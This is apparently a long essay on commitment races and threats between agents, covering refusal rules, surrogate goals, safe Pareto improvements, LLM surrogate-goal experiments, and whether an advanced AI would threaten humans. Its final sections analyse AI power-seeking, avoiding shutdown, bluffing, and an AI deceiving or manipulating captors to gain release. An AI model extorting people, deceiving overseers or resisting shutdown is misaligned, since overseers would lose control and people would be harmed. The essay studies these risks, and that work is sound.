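Open-mindedness can be exploited. A normal predictor who knows that Alice will settle on a $p$ of 0.2 can drive straight to make her think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can be both optimal according to the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality. If Alice accepts her new prior, she should be willing to take the occasional loss to a normal predictor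 to avoid crashing into a crazy one.

That seems right for an agent that has already made its commitment, but it doesn't end the race. Other agents can influence what occurs to Alice and when. Macé and colleagues also acknowledge that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because others can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily and will take it more seriously. The pressure to commit early then becomes pressure to stop being open-minded.

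Open-mindedness also leaves some costly commitments unchanged. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) starts from a counterfactual mugging repeated on a single coin toss. With the earlier stakes, an updateless agent that has seen heads pays 100 dollars on every repetition, losing 100,000 dollars over a thousand repetitions. Being open-minded, as Macé and colleagues define it, wouldn't stop the payments, because the agent had considered heads from the beginning.

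### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents face much less time pressure than Kokotajlo suggests. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than humans.) If another agent's commitment can influence an agent only once it has simulated the other agent, it can think for as long as it likes before running the simulation. It only has to commit before it runs the simulation and before its own thinking takes too much computation for others to simulate.

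Both sides would then choose their demands carefully but without seeing each other's, and the essay proposes a rule to limit the damage if the demands add up to slightly more than the whole. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. They take 50% each, and each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each loss triggers a smaller one on the other side, until both sides end up with 47%.

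More generally, if both demand $50+d$ per cent, the final share $x$ satisfies

$$x=(50-d)-\tfrac12\,(50+d-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=50-3d.$$

Two demands of 51% therefore destroy 6% of the pie, and two demands of 60% destroy 60%. Small errors cause only small losses, unlike in the all-or-nothing game, where an excess of one dollar costs all ten. The further penalty matters because without it an agent would lose nothing by being greedy. It could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%, and would still keep 49% if it met someone who asked for 51%.

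Within a few days the author had found two problems with the argument. The first is that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, and so be influenced before it had committed. At that point the author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The author called the second problem potentially fatal. An agent might add an exception to its policy, so that it yields to any opponent that turned itself into a rock before realising that the exception would exist. The agent then gets something from such opponents, and the exception can't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes everyone who knew about it. But if agents generally add this exception, an agent benefits from becoming a rock as long as it doesn't know that it will benefit, so it can again do better by committing early and in ignorance.

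A commenter on the essay replies that refusing a rock can still deter someone from creating it, even if the creator never simulated the agent that refuses, because the creator may have reasoned similarly enough for the two choices to be linked. The author thought this might better explain why commitment races would end fairly, but became less certain that they would. The rule for limiting damage doesn't depend on the answer, but it requires both sides to have adopted something like it before they clash.

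### When well-informed agents still fight

Wars between states raise a similar puzzle. War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually some division of what they are fighting over that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states still fail to agree on one.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 10. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. War is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to A and 3 − 1 = 2 to B, so any division that gives A between 6 and 8 is better for both. Fearon's first explanation for war is private information. If B believes that A has only a 40% chance of winning, B values war at 6 − 1 = 5. The two sides now want at least 11 between them, but the territory is worth only 10. A could tell B how strong it is, but A would claim the same strength if it were weak.

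His other main explanation applies even if both sides know everything relevant. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 70% to 95% next year, and the territory yields most of its value after that. War will then be worth 8.5 to A, which leaves at most 1.5 for B in any peaceful settlement. B can get 2 by fighting now. A would gladly promise it 3 to prevent this, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. (Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a holy site, but finds this less convincing because the sides can trade over other issues or draw lots.)

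Better means of commitment would solve the problem of A's broken promise, and agents that can read each other's code would have less private information. But the ability to commit also lets both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands. Macé and colleagues' model includes an example. If Alice thinks there is a 5% chance that the predictor is crazy, her best policy is to drive straight and accept that risk of a crash. She has considered every possibility and made no error, and when a crash is about to happen, she can be certain of it.

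So agents can fight even when they know everything about each other, if they committed before they learned it. Whether they would commit that early depends on how likely they thought the other side was to yield, and on how much they expected to lose if it didn't. Agents can reduce that loss in advance with the rule for dividing the pie, or with safe Pareto improvements, which are agreed changes to how a conflict plays out that leave neither side worse off.

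## Policies that resist unfair demands without setting out to harm

Yudkowsky denies that properly rational agents would run a commitment race. Committing first helps only if the other side gives in when they see the commitment, and he thinks only a foolish agent would do that reliably. If someone demanded $6 of the $10 in an ultimatum game, he would accept slightly less than five times in six. The other player would then average slightly less than $5, and would have done better to ask for $5, however early they had committed. Yudkowsky also wouldn't retaliate by working out what the other player most wants to avoid and threatening them with it, which he calls inverting a utility function. He doesn't want a world full of agents that do this.

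### Refusing some of the time

A responder who turns down every offer below 5 is safe from greedy proposers. But if a proposer honestly believes that 4.99 is fair, she refuses that too, and they both get nothing. A responder who accepts everything gets offers of 1. Yudkowsky suggests something in between. The responder accepts any offer of 5 or more, and accepts a lower offer $x$ with probability

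$$p(x)=\left(\frac{5}{10-x}\right)^{1.01}.$$

She therefore accepts an offer of 4 with probability $(5/6)^{1.01}$, or about 83%. The proposer keeps 6 when she accepts, so he averages 4.99, compared with 5 from an even split. She accepts an offer of 1 about 55% of the time, which gives him an average of 4.97. In general he averages

$$(10-x)\,p(x)=5\left(\frac{5}{10-x}\right)^{0.01},$$

which is below 5 for every offer below 5 and falls slowly as the offer gets worse. If the exponent were exactly 1, he would average 5 whatever he offered and would have no reason to be fair. Any exponent slightly above 1 gives him one.

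The responder loses something by following the rule when a proposer ignores it. She averages 3.33 from offers of 4, whereas she would get 4 each time if she always accepted them and nothing if she always refused.

The rule also helps when two agents sincerely disagree about what is fair. In the earlier dispute over 10 units of electricity, A considers an even split fair, while B thinks it should have 6.25 units. If both commit firmly to their own split, neither gets any. If A instead accepts the remaining 3.75 units slightly less than 80% of the time, they usually reach a deal, and B averages just under the 5 units A considers fair.

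All of this takes the fair share as given. Yudkowsky suggested the rule informally, and nobody has derived it from a decision theory. He has said that commitment races pose a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and that he was only describing properties a solution should have. So his denial is partly a conjecture that sufficiently rational agents would find something like this rule. Kokotajlo largely agrees with him about such agents, but is less sure that people will build them, or that an AI system would become one before getting caught in a race.

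### How people refuse

Yudkowsky compares his rule with acceptance rates from an experiment that he doesn't name:

| Offer | Rule accepts | People accept | Proposer's average under the rule | Proposer's average with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 79% | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 45% | 4.98 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 27% | 4.98 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 4.97 | 1.80 |

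People respond to an offer of 4 much as the rule prescribes, but they punish lower offers far more harshly. A proposer who offers 3 instead of 5 loses 1.65 on average, though a loss of a cent or two would be enough to discourage him. When offers are low, people seem to leave the proposer with about as much, on average, as he offered them.

The pattern differs slightly for people who score highly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Judging by a graph, they accept about 92% of offers of 4. A proposer who met only them would average 5.52 by offering 4 and 4.95 by offering 5, so he could take slight advantage of them.

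Yudkowsky suggests that harsh refusals might make sense if some responders are "doves", who accept most low offers. Suppose doves accept an offer of 3 nine times in ten, while everyone else accepts it seven times in ten. A proposer who offers 3 averages 6.30 from doves and 4.90 from the others. If more than one responder in fourteen is a dove, he averages more than the 5 he would get from an even split. The others then have to refuse more often to make low offers unprofitable again.

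This can't be the whole explanation. The 45% in the table is an average over all the responders, including any doves, and an average of 71% would have been low enough. People may be angry at stingy offers, or they may be used to dealing with the same people repeatedly, where a reputation for harshness is worth more than the money in one game.

### From low offers to threats

The same idea extends to threats: the target gives in just rarely enough that threatening it doesn't pay. Let $v$ be what the threatener would have got by dealing fairly. As an earlier calculation showed, a threat that gains $t$ if it succeeds and costs $c$ if it fails beats fair dealing only if the target gives in with probability above

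$$\frac{c+v}{t+c}.$$

So the target should give in slightly less often than that. In the ultimatum game with a demand of 6, $t$ is 6, $v$ is 5 and $c$ is 0, which gives five sixths again.

In a game of Chicken, suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and each driver gets -100 in a crash. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would average 2. A driver who sees that the other has thrown out his steering wheel can swerve just under 102/105 of the time, or about 97%, and he will still average slightly less than he would have got from the coin. She then crashes about 3% of the time, instead of every time as she would if she never swerved.

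The rule lets the target give in much less often in the running example, where the threatener demands 6 from a target that holds 10. The threatener has no fair claim to anything, so $v$ is 0, and it loses only 1 by inflicting the harm of 8. The target can therefore give in at most one time in seven. If the threatener carries out its threat after every refusal, the target averages about 2.3, barely more than the 2 it would get by always refusing. In general, the rule requires the target to refuse extortion almost every time when the threatener would lose little by carrying out the threat. Giving in most of the time is safe only if the demand is slightly too high or the threatener would lose a great deal in a fight.

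An agent can apply the rule without asking how the other side became committed. Against the rock with "$9" painted on it, the agent names 1 dollar about 55% of the time. The rock therefore averages slightly under 5 dollars, so nobody gains by committing to demand $9. The agent loses an average of about 45 cents even when nobody made the rock to exploit it, but that seems a reasonable price for giving people no reason to make such rocks.

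### What the rule depends on

The rule works well only if both sides have roughly the same idea of what is fair. If a proposer and a responder each believe they are owed 9 of the 10 dollars, he offers 1 and she accepts about 11% of the time. No policy could give both of them what they think they deserve, but under this one they usually both get nothing.

The Shapley value, which Yudkowsky uses in his example, is one candidate for a shared standard. It gives each player the average amount they add across all the orders in which the players could join. In the ultimatum game, the first player to join adds nothing, because one person can't make a deal alone, and the second adds 10. Each player is second in half the orders, so each gets 5.

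The ROSE value is a newer standard intended to stop agents from gaining by threatening to destroy things. In the running example, the threatener gets 3.5 under Nash's variable-threat model because it can do harm, so a target that treated Nash's result as fair would reward the threat. Under a standard that fully resists threats, the target would keep all 10. But agents still have to agree to use such a standard, and those that are good at threatening have the least reason to agree.

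The target must also recognise a threat and know what carrying it out would cost the threatener. A driver should swerve for a boulder rolling down a hill, since boulders don't roll more often towards people who swerve. A homeowner should pay the mortgage, because the bank would repossess the house for its own sake and not just to frighten other borrowers. With a real threat, a mistake about $c$ can lose the target a lot. If the target in the running example thinks the harm costs the threatener 10 when it really costs 1, it gives in up to 10/16, or 62.5%, of the time, and the threatener makes nearly 3.4 on average. Threateners usually like to pretend that a fight would cost them little, but this rule gives them a reason to exaggerate the cost.

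A target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs can't work out a safe probability at all, and may have to refuse every time.

Repeated offers cause another problem. If a responder judges each offer separately, a proposer can open with 1, which she accepts 55% of the time, and offer 5 if she refuses. This earns him 7.2 on average. She can prevent this by refusing to consider any later offer, but she will then also miss better offers made for honest reasons, such as one from a buyer whose other option has fallen through.

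A responder who revises her idea of a fair share when other people keep disagreeing with it can become exploitable again, because her rule penalizes low offers only slightly. A proposer who keeps offering 4 loses only about a cent per game compared with offering 5. If the responder concludes after a hundred games that 4 must be fair, he has spent less than a dollar to gain a dollar in every later game. With an exponent of 2 instead of 1.01, she would accept an offer of 4 only 69% of the time, and the low offer would cost him 83 cents a game. But when the two honestly disagreed by the same amount about what is fair, the deal would then fail 31% of the time instead of 17%.

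Refusals destroy value even when everything works as intended. At an offer of $4 out of $10, the two players together lose about $1.70 on average. Some waste may be unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and give agents no reason to lie about their utility functions, and Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to that proof.

DiGiovanni thinks people are too confident in solutions of this kind because, as with fair demands, other agents may not adjust their behavior. The rule ensures that nobody profits by threatening the agent, but others may still harm it, and if enough of them have already committed to their threats, they may ruin it.

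DiGiovanni gives a more specific example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. He imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either finds out. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But an AI system that visibly plans to withdraw encourages the other to demand more, so both may commit unconditionally.

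### Taking a commitment back

The boomerang protocol is a proposal for dealing with this delay. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. A commitment becomes binding after a fixed period, and the agent can withdraw it until then. An agent may make its decision depend on the decision of one that registered earlier, but not on the decision of one that registered later.

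Suppose the period is one minute and two drivers are playing Chicken. Alice registers the commitment "I drive straight" one second after the start, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before seeing hers. In the ordinary game they would now crash. Under the protocol, Bob can decide to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps hers, so his lapses and he swerves.

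The agents submit their decisions in scrambled form, which hides each decision but prevents the agent from changing it later. If Alice could prove early that she wouldn't withdraw, the race would start again. So anyone who learns her decision too soon can cancel her commitment, which gives her a strong reason not to tell Bob.

An optional rule lets the drivers improve on a hasty result. Suppose driving straight past a swerving opponent is worth 10 and swerving is worth −20. Bob proposes that they both stop, and that he pay Alice 1 and admit that she is the braver driver. Alice would get 11 and Bob −1, so both prefer this to Alice driving straight while Bob swerves. She can agree without giving up her advantage, because she can withdraw only if he goes through with the deal.

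Agents would still race to register, because the protocol rewards whoever does so first, but losing the race would no longer have to mean a crash. Bob could still refuse to withdraw, either to try to frighten Alice or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Getting agents to use the protocol is a larger problem. An agent that can bind itself convincingly by other means may prefer to do so, and it could also pay a trusted third party to submit its decision, to make its public statement of that decision believable. The shared system would need to be much more convenient or credible than the alternatives, probably because most other agents already used it.

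### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that threats will sometimes fail and try to make the result harmless. An agent can do this by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post.

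Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a strong wish to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. In the running example, suppose the target comes to dislike such a sphere exactly as much as the harm of 8, and the threatener would lose slightly less than 1 by making one. The threatener would now rather threaten to make the sphere. The target is just as likely to give in as before, so the threatener's prospects have hardly changed. But if the target refuses and the threatener makes the sphere, the failed threat destroys about 1 instead of 9, because the target keeps its 10 rather than being left with 2.

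A surrogate goal doesn't protect the target from extortion, because the target can still lose 6 by paying. The target can combine the goal with Yudkowsky's rule and pay at most one time in seven. The threatener then has no reason to make threats, and if it makes one anyway, the usual result is an unwanted sphere.

The goal has to meet several conditions:

- It shouldn't affect the agent's ordinary behaviour. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur, and the agent could also arrange to care about them only when somebody makes one to carry out a threat.
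- Others must believe that the agent has it. A threatener that suspects a trick will go back to threatening the original goal. After adopting the surrogate goal, the agent would also like to keep it secret, so it is easier to announce the change beforehand.
- A threatener shouldn't gain by threatening both goals at once. If the agent minds larger spheres more, a threatener that wants to raise the stakes can threaten a larger one.
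- It should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If making a sphere is legal and murder isn't, an agent that swaps death threats for sphere threats may get more of them. If threats become less profitable, threateners may punish the agent for making the change, and they would aim the punishment at its original goal.

The last condition is hard to meet because circumstances change and threateners may differ in what they can easily do. Better mining, for example, could make platinum cheap. The match can also fail when several people care about the same thing. If Alice's relatives have all chosen different surrogate goals, a threatener may prefer the original threat to kill Alice because it puts pressure on all of them at once.

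Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, objected that the modified agent wouldn't want to stay as it was. Once it really minds platinum spheres, it has the same reason as before to deflect threats, so it may adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, or it might delete the first so that nobody can use it against the agent. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* replies that the agent could commit itself to making no further changes, though Baumann admits it isn't clear how. An updateless agent may not need to change its values, because if the best policy is to respond to sphere threats as though spheres were terrible, it follows that policy anyway.

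The updateless version has a drawback. An agent that still doesn't mind spheres has to hand over 6 to prevent one, only because being that sort of agent would have been a good policy. This is the reverse of carrying out a failed threat, and anyone who thinks the threatener should stop once its threat has failed may object to the target's payment on the same grounds.

### Reducing the damage without settling the dispute

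Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Under DiGiovanni's definition, a safe Pareto improvement must leave no agent worse off, whatever the agents' original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on who should get what. They make the same demands as before and change only what happens when those demands are incompatible.

In one example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A will insist on a 50% share, while B will insist on 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Both can add a clause to their strategies: if the other side has the same clause and the negotiation fails, neither uses a doomsday device, and each just tries to take control. Neither lowers its demand, but a failure to agree is less destructive. They could go further and accept the result of a simulated war.

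*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives an example with exact payoffs. Melting ice has opened a sea route between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. A country whose navy is unopposed gets 5. If both countries expect to get that much, they can't agree on a settlement, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. They can, however, agree in advance on what to do for each combination of "navy" and "announce", then each write one of those words on a piece of paper, reveal it, and act as agreed.

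| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −5.5 and −5.5 |

Each new payoff is meant to be 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (For two navies this would give −4, not the −5.5 that Sauerberg and Oesterheld list.) This rule keeps the relative sizes of all gains and losses, so a country that would have sent its navy has the same reasons to write "navy". Neither country can end up worse off than if both had made the same choices for real, and usually both end up better off.

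The extra value comes from outcomes that the countries wouldn't have reached by themselves. Each could also claim the whole route, including the other's waters. If both do this but only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1. Neither would normally make such a claim, because claiming only the disputed part always serves it better. But the countries can commit to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of 8 and −1 and a one-third chance of the reverse. On average, this gives them 5 and 2. If both write "navy", the lottery is worth −5.5, because it gives a 5/8 chance of a real naval war and otherwise joint control. An even chance of war or joint control would give the −4 that the rule requires.

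The scheme assumes that the countries will keep to the agreement after they see the papers, and that they will play the paper game as they would have played the original. Courts or reputation could help with the first, because others can check what the countries do. The second seems plausible when the two games have the same structure, but people might well take more risks on paper than they would with a real navy.

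*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to schemes like this. Take a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9, two swerves give each driver 3, and a single swerve gives 1 to the driver who swerves and 5 to the other. The drivers can agree that if both choose to drive straight, they will both swerve instead and each pay 12 to an outsider. They still get −9 each, so choosing to drive straight is as risky for them as before, but nobody crashes. They sell the right to these payments in advance. If each chooses to drive straight with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the outsider expects to receive 24 × 1/36, or 2/3. Competing buyers would pay about that much, so each driver gains about 1/3 whatever happens in the game.

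Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When players could pay each other, schemes based on such symbolic choices produced larger and more frequent safe improvements than earlier methods. But payments also let the players redistribute the gains, which tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt. The original bargaining problem can therefore return on a smaller scale.

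Agents may also decline an improvement that would benefit everyone. If B knows that a failed negotiation no longer ends in doomsday, it has less to fear from demanding 90% instead of 80%, and A would then be worse off for having agreed to the change. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure the other side. The first is that an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. The second is that it makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that asks for 60% in either case, but would have asked for 50% had it known this from the start, meets the first condition and fails the second. It is an open question whether the second is necessary.

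*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to join a scheme that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances. Each must also expect that agents who stay out won't bargain harder against those who join. These conditions are demanding, especially when agents race to commit early to influence each other.

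DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that an early mistake could rule them out. For instance, developers might reasonably forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and work on persuading AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that the whole field amounts to about two and a half full-time researchers.

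### Language models with a surrogate goal

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first published experiments on whether language models can be given surrogate goals. The surrogate goal was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

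They wrote 101 such scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision in a fresh context that showed only the rewritten version.
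- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

For each scenario they sampled 20 responses and estimated how far the model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat differed from its original probability of giving in to the ordinary one. They then averaged the squares of these differences, so an average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to the target behaviour, followed closely by the three-step procedure, while the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning also worked better with the model's own responses than with responses from the more capable GPT-4.

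The ranking changed when Oesterheld and colleagues measured side effects. A model that protects money from burning in every situation has acquired a real but pointless goal, so they wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without any threat, for example in a bush fire. Behaviour changed by at most 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step procedure, depending on the model, by a little over 5 with the simple prompt, and by about 9 with fine-tuning. When models had to answer the simple prompt without reasoning first, it changed by more than 10. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. On balance, the three-step procedure looks best.

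These results come from old models. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024 and used GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure produced valid answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. With the original prompts, some models never gave in to any threat, so they would have passed the test trivially. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to serious ones. Oesterheld and colleagues rewrote the prompts until the models gave in to some serious threats and refused most pointless ones, so the models' choices are weak evidence of how they would respond to threats by default.

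The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. Outside the experiment, a target might respond to a smear campaign with advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also included no threatener, so they didn't test whether one would switch to the surrogate threat. A threatener would first have to believe that the agent responds to the surrogate threat just as it does to the ordinary one. With the three-step procedure, the model that makes the decision never sees the surrogate threat, so a threatener would probably want to inspect the software that does the rewriting.

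## Whether an advanced AI would seek power by threatening harm

Surrogate goals and careful refusals are only worth the trouble if somebody is likely to make threats. The argument that an advanced AI would threaten humans to gain power has six premises:

1. The AI wants resources that humans control.
2. It chooses whole policies, or can bind itself in some other way.
3. It can do serious harm.
4. Humans can tell that it is committed to doing the harm.
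5. They would concede.
6. Threatening them is better for the AI than its alternatives, such as taking over or cooperating.

The argument works only if all six are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be about 26%.

### What the AI wants

The usual reason to think an AI would seek what humans have is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI with the goal of curing diseases and one with the goal of making paperclips could both use more computers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) studies this idea with a formal model. In the model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its power at any point is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can still bring about. To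 represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney gives it a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance.

He proves that if one position lets the agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first position extends the agent's range of options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to get there.

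But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and it may then be impossible to rank the options by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that likes nine of the ten outcomes is certain to get one of them with the veto, but has only a 92% chance with the boost. An agent that likes only one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it with the veto and a 25% chance with the boost. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no measure of power that ranks every pair of positions can reliably predict what random agents will choose.

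Adopting a threshold policy seems to be a choice of this kind. It may get the AI things it couldn't have had otherwise, but it gives up peaceful trade and commits the AI to an act that leaves it worse off if the target refuses. So Tarsney's results give some reason to expect an AI to want more resources, but no general reason to expect it to threaten people for them. He also leaves open when an agent that seeks power will try to take it away from others. If a group of friends will go along with whatever pizza anyone suggests, each of them has complete power over the toppings. They only have to compete for power if they want different things and won't defer to each other.

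Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and power, few pursue a lot at great expense to others, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would go that far, and he finds that the power-seeking theorems don't.

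One of these results, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is that under most reward functions an agent does better by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown. But their example treats shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of states, called Dreamland, which the agent also can't leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there.

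Thorstad's objection is in one way weaker against threats than against takeover, because an extortionist needn't want to rule the world. An AI might demand only some computing power. But it would still have to be willing to hurt people for it, which is the point of his bank example. The best reply is that nobody has shown that advanced AI systems will have scruples like his. He argues that the theorems give too little support to the fear of power-seeking, not that AI systems won't seek power. Tarsney, who doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

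### Whether it could commit itself and do the harm

An AI system might be too inconsistent to follow a threshold policy. The philosopher Carlsmith discusses this kind of limit in an essay on when AI systems would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways nobody intended. To do so, an AI must be able to make plans and carry them through, and its plans must include rogue ones. A threatener must be even more consistent, because it has to carry out its threat after the threat has failed.

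The premise that the AI chooses whole policies is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it doesn't require an unusual decision theory. As earlier examples showed, an agent that follows causal decision theory can rewrite its own code, leave the decision to an automatic device, or carry out a threat because other targets are watching.

Carlsmith adds that the AI must care about consequences far enough ahead to use the power it gains. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to benefit from hacking into more computers. But a threat can get results sooner than a takeover, so a less patient AI might still threaten harm.

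Developers can try to keep an AI from being able to do serious harm by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Carlsmith calls this "option control", while "motivation control" means shaping what the AI wants. But an AI needs some real access to be useful, and a system that runs a power grid can also switch it off. Doing damage is generally easier than taking control, so an AI that couldn't run a country might still be able to cripple its hospitals. To get a concession of 4 units, it only needs to be able to do 5 units of harm and convince people that the harm is at least 80% likely.

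### Whether humans could tell

The weakest premise, at least for threats against humans, may be that humans can tell whether the AI is committed. Nobody can read an AI system's weights well enough to find out what it would do if humans refused its demand. Humans might believe the threat anyway, but then the AI could bluff instead of committing itself.

Suppose an AI demands 4 units of value and would lose 2 by carrying out its threat. If humans concede to a committed AI with probability 0.6, its expected gain is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. A bluffer also gains 4 when humans concede. If it loses nothing when they refuse, it does better than the committed AI as long as humans concede to it more than 40% of the time. So the AI has a reason to be committed only if humans are substantially more likely to give in to a committed AI than to a bluffer.

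The same difficulty makes it hard for humans to rely on an AI's promises. Soares argues that people misunderstand logical decision theory (LDT) when they hope an AI following it would be kind to humans because LDT agents cooperate with each other. Even in Newcomb's problem, an LDT agent would take both boxes if someone had filled the opaque one regardless of its choice.

Suppose humans have locked up an AI that only wants to make paperclips, and they offer to release it in return for half the universe. They inspect its code and decide there is a 50% chance that it would keep the bargain. They let it out because a quarter of the universe on average is better than they expect from the next AI. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so this AI's later choice to keep or break the bargain made no difference to its release, and it gets twice as many paperclips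 by keeping everything.

For the bargain to work, the humans would have to understand this particular AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its side of the deal. Soares suspects that people who could do that could also build an AI that was on their side from the start. He doesn't think trading with a hostile AI is strictly impossible, but he expects the AI to find it easier to deceive or manipulate the humans than to make itself trustworthy.

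Soares's test also applies to threats, since an AI gains from being committed to a threat only if what humans do depends on whether it is committed. An AI could try to meet the test without making its whole mind readable, either by carrying out some small threats first or by putting the harm under the control of a simple device that engineers can inspect. This seems feasible for a threat to destroy a database, but much less so for a threat that depends on how the AI will choose to act years later.

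### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat of the second kind is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't done what they could to help create it. Even a benevolent AI might do this, because the earlier it existed, the more good it could do. If the people had died, it could punish simulations of them. Anyone who read the argument would supposedly have to help build the AI or be punished. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which drew much more attention to it.

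Here, the concession $t$ is help in creating the AI, and $c$ is what the AI loses by carrying out the punishment. As with any failed threat, a causal agent would carry out the punishment only to influence somebody else. An LDT agent would punish people only if their decision had depended on its policy.

Their decision almost certainly didn't depend on it. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can see the hitchhiker's face, but nobody in 2010 could inspect or simulate an AI that didn't exist yet. They could only guess what such an AI might do. Someone who helped because of a frightening guess would have helped just the same if the real AI had turned out never to punish anyone. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a person helps if the AI's policy is to punish, and $q_0$ the probability if it isn't. Punishing pays only if

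$$(q_1-q_0)\,t > (1-q_1)\,c.$$

If people are guessing, $q_1$ equals $q_0$ and the left side is zero, so the AI would waste its resources no matter how much it wanted to exist sooner.

Even if people's guesses are very slightly better than chance and $t$ is enormous, the direction of the guesses matters too. Another possible AI might punish people for helping to build its rival, and a person who can't tell which AI will exist has no reason to obey one more than the other. People can also decide to ignore all such threats, which lowers $q_1$ and makes punishment less worthwhile.

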